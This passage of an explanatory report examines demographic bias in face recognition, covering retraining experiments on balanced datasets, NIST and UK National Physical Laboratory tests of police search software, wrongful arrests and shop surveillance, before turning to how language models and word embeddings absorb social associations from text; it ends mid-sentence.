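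The audit showed that outcomes were unequal but could not show what caused this. The skewed datasets that Buolamwini and Gebru described were public test sets, and the companies' own training data might have been quite different.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018. The three companies had cut their overall error by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% on darker-skinned women. This suggests that publicity pushed the named companies to act, although other differences between the firms could have contributed. It also shows that companies could fix large errors of this kind within months. Because the retest covered only finished products, we can't tell whether the companies used new data, a new training method or both. We also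 can't use results from 2018 to judge products on sale now.

### Whether equal numbers give equal accuracy

People usually explain gaps like these by arguing that some groups are rare in the training data, that this makes a system worse at recognising them, and that equal numbers would therefore remove the gap. The counts above support the first claim. Testing the other two requires experiments that change the data and retrain the system.

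There is good evidence that models make more errors on groups that are rare in their training data, at least when a group is missing altogether. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained a face recognition model on 7,000 people from each of their dataset's four categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), then trained four more models, each with one category left out. The test was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy on African pairs fell from 92.92% to 80.25% when African faces were left out of training. The smaller amount of training data explains little of this drop, because accuracy on the other three groups fell by less than one point. Leaving out Asian faces lowered accuracy on Asian pairs by about 9 points, and leaving out Caucasian or Indian faces lowered accuracy on those groups by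 4 or 5.

In the same experiment, equal numbers did not remove the gap. The model trained on 7,000 people from every category was still wrong about 7.08% of African pairs and 4.33% of Caucasian pairs. The model trained on no Caucasian faces had the smallest differences between groups. It was less accurate than the balanced model for every group, and the gap narrowed because accuracy fell most for Caucasian faces.

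Albiero and colleagues ran a more detailed test on men and women. They drew seven training sets from each of two datasets, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. One of the seven was the full dataset, and another had men removed until the numbers of men and women matched. The other five were smaller, all the same size, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They trained a standard network on each of the 14 sets with each of three loss functions, which produced 42 models. For each model, they set the face-match threshold so that one in 100,000 pairs of different people would wrongly pass, then measured how many same-person pairs passed.

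The next table gives these percentages for the most accurate combination, the MS1MV2 dataset with a loss function called combined margin, which pushes the model's representations of different people's faces further apart. The test photographs are police mugshots from the MORPH collection.

| Women's share of training set | White men | White women | Gap | Black men | Black women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
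| 0% | 99.50 | 94.94 | 4.56 | 99.81 | 97.88 | 1.93 |
| 25% | 99.21 | 96.51 | 2.70 | 99.78 | 98.58 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 99.24 | 97.45 | 1.79 | 99.72 | 98.44 | 1.28 |
| 75% | 98.59 | 97.57 | 1.02 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 90.91 | 97.71 | −6.80 | 94.79 | 98.35 | −3.56 |

When trained on equal numbers of men and women, the models still recognised men more accurately. The gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the training set, partly because accuracy for men fell. Among white people, increasing the share of women from 50% to 75% raised accuracy for women by 0.12 points and lowered it for men by 0.65.

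In the preprint's tables, the best models had the smallest gap when trained on the set with 75% women, out of five equal-sized sets. This was true on both sets of mugshots and both other collections of test photographs. The 2023 overview also gives 75% women, but the preprint's abstract reports the opposite, that the gap was smallest with more male images than female ones. In a separate comparison, the full MS1MV2 set, about two-thirds male by image, gave higher accuracy for both sexes than the balanced version in three of four tests, and a slightly smaller gap on the mugshots. But the full set had about 5.8 million images and the balanced one 3.8 million, so its larger size may explain the difference.

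Balancing did help in some conditions. With softmax, an older loss function, removing photographs of men improved accuracy for both sexes in every test. When Albiero and colleagues removed 537,114 photographs of men from VGGFace2 and retrained the model, the share of same-person pairs of Black women it recognised rose from 70.08% to 84.77%. Balancing could therefore help or hurt, depending on how the model was trained. Even so, models trained on the larger balanced sets were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 tests.

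Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, ran similar experiments on race, using the same four categories as Huber and colleagues. They measured bias as the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero when all four are equal. In one experiment, they trained each model on a single category. A model trained only on African faces judged 75.0% to 85.5% of pairs correctly, depending on the group. A model trained only on Asian faces did much worse, with 71.8% on Asian pairs and 58.6% on African pairs. Models trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces were even more accurate on Asian pairs than the model trained on Asian faces.

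Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that training only on African faces produced less bias than training on a balanced set, but this does not hold in every comparison. The accuracies they list for the African-only model have a variance of 14.6, slightly higher than the 13.5 for a balanced model elsewhere in the paper, although the two models' training sets contained different numbers of people.

To control for size, they built 89 training sets with different racial proportions, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. Raising the African share from 25% to 30% and cutting each of the others to 23.3% lowered the variance in accuracy across groups from 13.53 to 8.24, while average accuracy stayed at 74.8%. African accuracy rose by 1.3 points and Caucasian accuracy fell by 1.4, so about half of the narrowing of the gap between those two groups came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces.

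The results are too erratic to treat 30% as a target. A mix with 28% African faces had a variance of 12.2, while one with 25% African and 35% Indian faces had 6.9. Given this spread, the best of the 89 mixes probably did well partly by luck. The lowest variance of all came from a set that was three-quarters Asian and one-quarter African, with no Caucasian or Indian faces, which few developers would choose.

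A dataset with equal numbers of people from each group can still treat the groups differently in other ways. In the balanced dataset that Gwilliam and colleagues used, Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture than they did in the test photographs, while African and Caucasian faces did not. The number of photographs per person also matters, since adding five photographs of each existing person nearly always improved accuracy more than adding the same number of photographs of new people. A developer with very few examples of some group therefore has good reason to collect more, but should choose the final mix by testing the model on each group, because equal numbers don't guarantee equal accuracy.

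### Other causes of the gaps

If a gap between demographic groups remains after balanced training, something else must contribute to it. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST, whose tests the next section covers, measured large differences between groups but did not investigate the causes. Several university teams have since tried to isolate those causes, mostly by changing which test photographs they compare.

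Hair is the best-supported cause of women's missed matches. Long hair covers the ears and the sides of the face, so the software has less of the face to compare. In most of the MORPH photographs, the face takes up 25% to 45% of the picture for women and 45% to 70% for men. In an experiment described in the 2023 overview, researchers blacked out the areas where women's faces rarely show, then picked photographs of men with the same visible area as the women's. For both Black and white people, women's rate of missed matches became equal to men's or slightly lower, even though the model had learned from data with too few women and was not retrained.

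Women still had more wrong matches than men, because the model rated pairs of different women as more alike than pairs of different men. The overview suggests that women's faces are inherently more similar, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the models Albiero and colleagues trained only on women recognised women better than men in most of their tests.

Wrong matches matter because most working systems use the same threshold for everybody. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that on three collections of photographs taken in controlled conditions, a threshold that let through one wrong match in 100,000 for men let through about one in 10,000 for women. They also tested the effects of facial expression, head angle, hair over the forehead and makeup. Their measure, d-prime, is the distance between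 a model's scores for same-person pairs and for different-person pairs, so a higher value means fewer mistakes. On mugshots of white people, it was 1.375 lower for women than for men. Keeping only neutral expressions reduced the difference to 1.034, and keeping only women without makeup reduced it to 0.865. Expression and makeup seem to explain part of the gap, but no single factor removed it.

The evidence on skin tone is less clear than headlines about *Gender Shades* suggested. One study covered in the overview, which looked only at Black men, took pairs of different men whom the software had confused or nearly confused and compared their skin tones with those of ordinary pairs, which it told apart easily. If darker skin caused wrong matches, the confused pairs should have had darker skin, but the two sets had almost the same range of tones. This is good evidence that differences in skin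 tone among Black men have little effect on wrong matches. The study cannot settle the comparison with white people because it included hardly any men with light skin.

Lighting is easier to change than skin or hair. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared similarity scores for pairs of mugshots of the same woman in the MORPH dataset. White women's pairs scored lower than Black women's, which put white women at greater risk of missed matches. Many of the white women's mugshots were overexposed, and in at least 2,197 of 10,941, a quarter or more of the face was close to pure white, which wipes out detail.

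Pangelinan and colleagues then chose 1,000 pairs per group in which both photographs had almost the same brightness, which shrank the distance between the two groups' similarity scores by 46.8%. Choosing 3,000 pairs per group with a good spread of light and dark tones across the face shrank it by 57.6%, and scores rose for both groups. The number of errors might change by more or less than this. The results suggest that police could narrow the gap in scores by taking better-lit mugshots.

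Bad labels can matter more than any of these. The combined margin models trained on VGGFace2 accepted only about 0.01% of same-person pairs on IJB-B, a set of difficult web photographs. Albiero and colleagues first suspected that VGGFace2 had too few people. To test this, they trained again on the same number of people from MS1MV2, which other researchers had cleaned by hand, and accuracy rose to 41.87% for men and 20.58% for women. Their best guess is that VGGFace2 contains many photographs under the wrong name.

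Training data may still matter. A model trained on thousands of overexposed faces, or on photographs of the same women with many different hairstyles, might handle such variation well. The hair and lighting experiments can't rule this out because they changed only the test photographs. They do show that counting men and women in the training set is a poor way to find out why a gap exists.

### A benchmark built with consent

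Separating these causes requires test photographs with detailed, accurate descriptions. Sony AI built such a set, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and 44.7% of the photographs are from Africa. Participants submitted photographs of themselves, agreed to this specific use, and can withdraw at any time without losing their pay. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. Annotators added details such as body outlines and joint positions.

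Sony collected 28,703 photographs to arrive at the final set for FHIBE, a dataset for testing models. The photographs cost an average of $10.75 each, and Sony spent about $450,000 more on checking, legal work and a data platform. At that price per photograph, a training set the size of MS1MV2 would cost around $62 million, so this method is far from replacing web scraping as a source of training data.

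Xiang and colleagues used it to test well-known open models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining bodies. The models tended to do best on people who were young, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, had darker skin or had African ancestry, but there were many exceptions. One face-finding model did best on a group of women with African ancestry and worst on a group of men with European ancestry, while another did best on a group of women with Asian ancestry and worst on a group of men with African ancestry.

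The detailed descriptions helped explain some of the gaps. One face-finding model missed more men than women partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Three face recognition models were less accurate for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues traced this to more varied hairstyles, which fits the Notre Dame findings. They suggest that developers make models robust to changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women.

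FHIBE also shows that the direction of a measured bias can depend on the benchmark. Models that find people in pictures did better on people with darker skin in FHIBE, but better on people with lighter skin in *FACET* (2023), a benchmark of 32,000 images in which hired annotators judged skin tone by eye. For one of these models, Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible, and that skin tone made no significant difference in pictures showing most of the body.

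FHIBE may miss errors that appear in harder conditions, because the people in its photographs tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the frame, and most models scored higher on it than on web pictures.

Xiang and colleagues also tested CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that connect images with text, both several years old by then. CLIP could label people male, female or unspecified. It chose "unspecified" for 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of people who use "she", which suggests that it treated men as the default. It also tended to place people of African ancestry outdoors, and people of African or Asian ancestry in the countryside. When the researchers asked BLIP-2 what crime a person had committed, which an ordinary photograph can't show, it gave toxic answers more often for men, people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry.

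*FairLens* (2026), a newer benchmark for models that connect pictures with language, deliberately includes questions of this kind. It pairs 1,505 photographs of adults with questions set in professional, legal and clinical situations. Some questions supply enough context for a sound answer. Others cannot be answered soundly from the photograph alone, so a model that answers them anyway may be relying on the person's appearance.

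## Facial recognition in police and public use

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. Phones and passport gates use one-to-one matching, which compares a new picture with a stored picture of the person the user claims to be. Police mostly use one-to-many matching, in which the software compares a photograph of an unknown person (the probe image) with every picture in a reference database and returns a list of the best matches. Police can limit the list to matches above a chosen score, called the face-match threshold.

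False matches and missed matches harm different people. On a phone, a missed match locks out the owner and a false match lets in a stranger. In a police search, a missed match means officers fail to identify someone whose picture they hold. That mostly hurts the victim of the crime, or the family if police are looking for a missing person. A false match puts an innocent person on a list of possible suspects, even if they were nowhere near the crime, because they resemble the suspect and have a picture in the database. Live facial recognition cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, so a false match puts a passer-by at risk.

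Large databases make false matches more likely. Suppose the chance that pictures of two different people score above the threshold is f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search of N pictures returns at least one wrong person is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the chance of wrongly matching two different people is one in a million per comparison, a search of 180,000 pictures has about a 16% chance of returning at least one wrong person. A search of 19 million pictures returns 19 wrong matches on average. These estimates come from a model that assumes the software compares the searched face with each picture in turn. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a summary of the US standards institute's tests, some search software does not work this way, so testers have to measure its errors separately.

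### What NIST found

NIST published its main study of demographic differences in December 2019, which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one matching, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Women had more false matches than men. Missed matches varied much less, usually by less than a factor of three. Some one-to-many search algorithms showed no measurable difference in false matches.

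In NIST's tests, several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, unlike most of the others. This suggested that training data mattered, since those developers had probably trained on more East Asian faces. But NIST could not confirm this explanation because it tested finished products without seeing their training data.

NIST's newest tables date from March 2025. To measure false matches, NIST compares good frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall are false matches, then calculates a separate false match rate for each combination of five regions, five age groups and two sexes.

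The gaps can be very large even for an accurate algorithm. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, quotes the Federation of American Scientists as saying that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false match rate 358 times as high among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. This figure compares the extremes of 50 small groups, while the earlier range compared broad racial groups, so it does not mean that bias has grown since 2019. NIST also divides the worst group's rate by the average for all groups, which is less sensitive to one unusually low rate.

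NIST gives different causes for missed matches and false matches. Missed matches depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall and very short people at an angle. False matches also occur with excellent photos, mainly because some faces are anatomically similar. An algorithm may also give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than from another, which NIST says can happen when the training data has too few examples of a group. The retraining experiments in the previous section make that explanation plausible, but they do not show how much of the gap in any commercial product comes from its training data.

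### Testing the UK police database

The most detailed public test of a system that police were using comes from Britain. The Police National Database (PND) holds about 19 million custody photos, and police run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The search software, from the German company Cognitec, was already old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates that version to 2020 and notes several later updates.

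The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, describes a facial recognition test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 reference images, nearly all real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white). The volunteer's own picture was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

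When the laboratory set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the ranking was nearly perfect for every group. But without a threshold, the software also returns a list when the person is not in the database, and everyone on that list is the wrong person. A threshold is supposed to prevent this, and most of the differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied one.

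The table shows the results at five thresholds. A high TPIR means few missed matches, and a high FPIR means many false ones.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | TPIR, Black men | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
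| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.8, nearly all the false matches for Black people came from searches for women. The rate for Black men was 0.4%. By age, the rate was 3.3% for people aged 12 to 20, 5.2% for those in their twenties, and 0.1% for those over 41.

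Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software missed 17% of the Black men in the database and 1% of the Asian men. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a good compromise on these photographs. Compared with 0.8, it removed more than 90% of the false matches, while the correct match rate fell by 1.6 percentage points overall and by 3.6 points for Black men.

These rates do not apply directly to police work. The test photographs were sharp and mostly frontal, while police often have only a frame from a security camera. The PND is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so it contains many more people who might resemble a suspect, and it has a different mix of ethnic groups. The test is good evidence that one algorithm treated groups unequally under fixed conditions. It did not cover Cognitec's training data, so it cannot show whether those data caused the gap.

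### How firm the "100 times" figure is

The test became known for the claim that the software made about 100 times as many mistakes on some groups as on others, but people have used that number for different comparisons. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the Home Secretary, uses it to compare error rates for Asian faces (4.0%) and white faces (0.04%). *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses "almost 100 times" to compare the rates for Black women (9.9%) and white women (0.1%).

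Both ratios depend on a very small denominator. The 168 white volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches for people not in the database, so a rate of 0.04% amounts to about one false match. The laboratory's standard error is also 0.04%, as it would be if one white volunteer produced false matches and the other 167 produced none. A false match from one more white volunteer would have lowered the ratio to about 50, and the ratio would have been undefined if no white volunteer had produced one.

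The white rate is based on a single false match, so the true rate could be more than five times as high. The Asian rate would then be about 18 times the white rate, which is still a large difference and very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that false matches were much rarer for white people is strong, but the figure of 100 does not reliably measure how much rarer.

The ratio also depends on the threshold. The false match rate for Black people was 4.4 times the rate for white people at a threshold of 0.7, 10 times at 0.75, and nearly 140 times at 0.8. Over the same range, the difference between the two rates shrank from 39 percentage points to 5.5. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut false matches for Black people by almost nine-tenths, although the system would seem much less fair to anyone who looked only at the ratio.

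### Who police search for

When police search stored pictures, a false match wrongly identifies someone in the database, usually of the same ethnic group and sex as the person in the probe image. Who ends up on a list of suspects therefore depends partly on whom police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by reweighting its searches.

With equal numbers of probe images from each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the list and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does.

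That does not make the algorithm's effect small. The next table compares the laboratory's estimates with each group's share of the arrests it used for reweighting.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

Asian men appear nearly four times as often as their share of arrests would suggest, and Black women about nine times. The two columns would match if the software made errors equally often for every group and always returned someone of the same group as the person in the search photo. The arrest figures may also reflect unequal policing. If so, even software with equal error rates would expose some groups to more false matches, because police would search for them more often.

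Something similar may be happening with face scans on officers' phones. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone in the street and check the picture against custody photographs and other databases. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, gives the force's figures for 2025. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the 271 people scanned, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested. These figures reflect whom officers chose to scan and don't measure the software's accuracy. The force said the figures raise "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

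### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned the test that found bias in the PND software. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

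According to the council's own documents, the higher threshold had "significantly" reduced the impact of bias by race, age and sex, but had also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them "results of limited benefit".

This fall is much steeper than we would expect from the laboratory results. Suppose that half of 1,000 searches are for people in the database. At the test's rates, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would cut the number of searches that return anyone from about 509 to 460. In the real system, that number fell by three-quarters. Perhaps many of the lost matches were wrong, because a database of 19 million pictures contains many lookalikes. Or perhaps many were right, but blurred pictures from security cameras scored too low to pass. To find out, police would need to know how many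 matches led to the right person. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote count only possible matches, so we can't tell from the complaint how many of the lost leads were useful.

The Home Office and the council have refused to say which threshold police now use, but the Home Office says that at the police setting the software returned the right person in over 99% of the searches where that was possible. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where the differences in false matches were large. CaraComp quotes official figures showing that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. Both percentages suggest that police did not go back to the stricter setting.

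Other officials learned of the problem late. Ministers knew of it from October 2024, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Home Office did not publish the test until December 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the data protection regulator earlier, despite its regular meetings with the Home Office and police. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women and uneven performance across racial groups.

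### Other algorithms and the replacement

The laboratory had already used the same volunteers to test NeoFace, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. It found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at the setting the Metropolitan Police used for live cameras, but Black people received more false alerts at lower settings. The result at the police setting is encouraging but inconclusive, because there were so few false alerts that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

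The government has chosen software from the French company Idemia to replace the Cognitec algorithm. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister (Jones, 2026) said the laboratory had tested the new software and shown that "it can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". That statement is weaker than it sounds, because the old software also had a setting with no difference in false matches. At 0.9 it made no false matches, but it missed more of the people police were looking for, especially Black men. Judging the replacement also requires knowing how many correct matches it returns at its fair settings and whether police will use those settings. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary whether police would be required to use them.

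The old software was probably still in use for at least part of 2026. Jones said in March that police would test the new service "in the coming months" before any decision on a wider rollout. One chief constable, acting for all forces, would still choose the threshold. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary reported on police face searches in November and still found an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

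Live cameras use separate software and are spreading quickly. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using them in March 2026. Sky News' *Facial recognition to be 'rolled out' across UK* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its cameras after a study found them significantly more likely to correctly identify Black people than others. The difference is in correct matches, so it affects people who are on the watchlist, and a wanted white person would be more likely to walk past unnoticed. The force said in March that an update had fixed the problem.

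Police often report false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned, which makes them look extremely rare. In a trial in Western Australia, described in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces. Police made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, or about one for every 153,000 faces. But an officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most about one alert in 15 was wrong. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the way police calculated the error rate.

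### From a match to an arrest

A false match leads to a wrongful arrest only if several people fail to catch the mistake. In Britain, a trained operator is supposed to compare the returned pictures with the probe image and pass any likely match to an investigating officer. The officer must treat the match as a lead and look for other evidence before acting. The Home Office cites these checks when defending the system.

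The inspectorate found weaknesses at each stage. According to Bot Mutiny, which summarises the Guardian's account of the report, some users had uploaded blurred probe images or pictures with several faces. Some investigators did not know that a match is not evidence, and some did too little to corroborate matches before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied on matches so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Police had also kept custody pictures they should have deleted, so people could be falsely matched through a database they should no longer be in.

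Wilding and Boffey say that by November 2025 forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from PND searches to the police chiefs' council. This is weak evidence that none had happened, because forces may not recognise or report their own mistakes, and the inspectors found that police did not always record their searches. The Joint Committee on Human Rights cites a February 2026 Guardian report about an Asian man police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away after a facial recognition error. The committee asked the Home Secretary how many such arrests there had been.

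The best-documented American case is that of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Detroit shop. State police used facial recognition software to compare a poor still from the shop's security video with photographs they held, and the software wrongly returned Williams's driving licence picture as a possible match. The poor image made this error more likely.

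The remaining errors were human. A detective showed a security contractor a line-up of six photographs that included Williams's. The contractor, who had seen the thief only in the same video, picked out Williams. Police treated her choice as confirmation, obtained a warrant and arrested him in front of his family in January 2020. They held him for about 30 hours. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to stop making arrests based only on a face search, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

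The line-up rule addresses a problem that would remain even if the witness had seen the crime. The software searches a large database for the person who looks most like the suspect. If it returns the wrong person, that person probably resembles the suspect closely, and a witness choosing between this lookalike and five others will tend to choose the lookalike. The witness's choice doesn't independently confirm the software's match, because both are based on the same resemblance. Independent evidence has to come from something else, such as phone location records, a fingerprint or an alibi.

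By January 2025, The Washington Post had identified at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. In most of these cases, ordinary checks would have cleared the suspect. More cases have since emerged, and CaraComp has covered a wrong match that put a grandmother in jail for six months. All such counts are minimums, because police often do not tell defendants that facial recognition software produced the lead.

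Most of the people in the known American cases are Black. This pattern would appear if the software made more false matches on Black faces, but also if Black people were overrepresented in police databases or if police searched for Black suspects more often. With so few known cases, and no record of all the searches that led to them, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

Better algorithms would reduce the number of wrong leads, but officers who trust matches too much would still act on the rest. A more accurate system might also make them less careful. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that police use of facial recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate.

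The British government now plans to set rules in law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and an independent oversight body that can enforce standards. The inspectors also wanted a clearer legal framework, because forces struggled to work out their legal basis for searching and what safeguards they had to give the public.

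### Facial recognition in shops

Shops use live facial recognition to spot people whom staff suspect of theft. The watchlist is private, many of the people on it have no conviction, and a shop assistant may check the alerts on a phone.

The best-known enforcement case concerns Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the company settled with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The commission's complaint describes thousands of false alerts. One person's entry on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in under a week, in over 130 stores across the country. After another false alert, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

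The commission alleged that false alerts were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. So even with equal error rates, people in Black, Hispanic and Asian neighbourhoods would have faced more wrongful accusations.

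The complaint mostly blamed Rite Aid's conduct. The company had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it or tracked false alerts afterwards. Staff had filled the watchlist with low-quality pictures from security cameras and phones, and the company had not properly warned them that an alert might be wrong. The complaint did not trace the unequal results to the software's training data, and poor watchlist pictures could have caused many of the errors regardless of that data.

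In some recent British cases, human error rather than the software may have been to blame. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff at a Sainsbury's in south London took Warren Rajah's shopping from him and told him to leave. Sainsbury's later said that the system had correctly issued an alert about someone else and that staff had approached the wrong man. Facewatch, the supplier, also blamed human error, as it did for an incident at a B&M store in Cardiff, where staff accused Byron Long of having stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. Security video showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats.

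An error rate for the software would not include either incident, although both men were publicly treated as thieves. Shops would have to record every confrontation and its outcome to find out how often this happens and to whom. At present, customers may have to prove the mistake themselves. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of his face to prove that he was not on the watchlist.

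## How associations in text become associations in language models

A face recognition model needs somebody to label each photograph, but a language model can learn from plain text, because the text already contains the right answers. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the word the writer used more likely.

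A model learns social patterns through the same adjustment. Suppose that in the training text, "The nurse said that" is always followed by "she" or "he", and "she" is three times as common. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 50% has an average loss of 1 bit. One that gives "she" 75% and "he" 25% has an average loss of 0.81 bits, the lowest possible. Associating nurses with women improves the model's predictions of this text, so training stores the association without anyone intending it.

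### Counting words that appear together

Raw counts of how often words appear together are a poor measure of association, because common words appear near almost every other word. Suppose a small collection contains 1,000 sentences, each with one of two job titles and one of two pronouns.

| | she | he | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| engineer | 150 | 650 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

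"She" appears 150 times with each job, yet the table clearly links it with nurses. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this link by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

"Nurse" appears in 20% of the 1,000 sentences and "she" in 30%, so if the words were unrelated, about 6% of the sentences, or 60, would contain both. The actual number is 150, which is 2.5 times as many, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32. "Engineer" and "she" also appear together in 150 sentences, but the expected number is 240, so their PMI is −0.68. The PMI is −1.49 for "nurse" and "he" and 0.22 for "engineer" and "he". A positive PMI means that two words appear together more often than they would if they were unrelated, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often.

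Even a corrected count can mislead, because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what they assume. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse". A program that estimated the gender of nurses only from the word directly before "nurse" would wrongly find that most are men.

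### From counts to word embeddings

A word embedding avoids some of this problem by using all the words that appear near a given word. It represents each word as a list of numbers, typically about 300, that act as coordinates. Word2vec, a widely used method, starts with random numbers. It takes a word from the text, tries to predict the words around it, and adjusts the numbers so that the real neighbours score higher and randomly chosen words score lower. "Nurse" and "midwife" both appear near "patient", "ward" and "she", so they receive similar adjustments and end up close together. In the same way, "nurse" can end up closer to "woman" than to "man", despite the mentions of male nurses.

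The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used this measure to check embeddings for biases that psychologists had already found in people (*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, 2016; published in *Science* in 2017). Psychologists measure such biases with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. If people sort faster when female names share a button with family words than with career words, that counts as an association between female names and family.

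The embedding version replaces reaction times with cosines. Let A be a set of female words and B a set of male words. The association of a word w is

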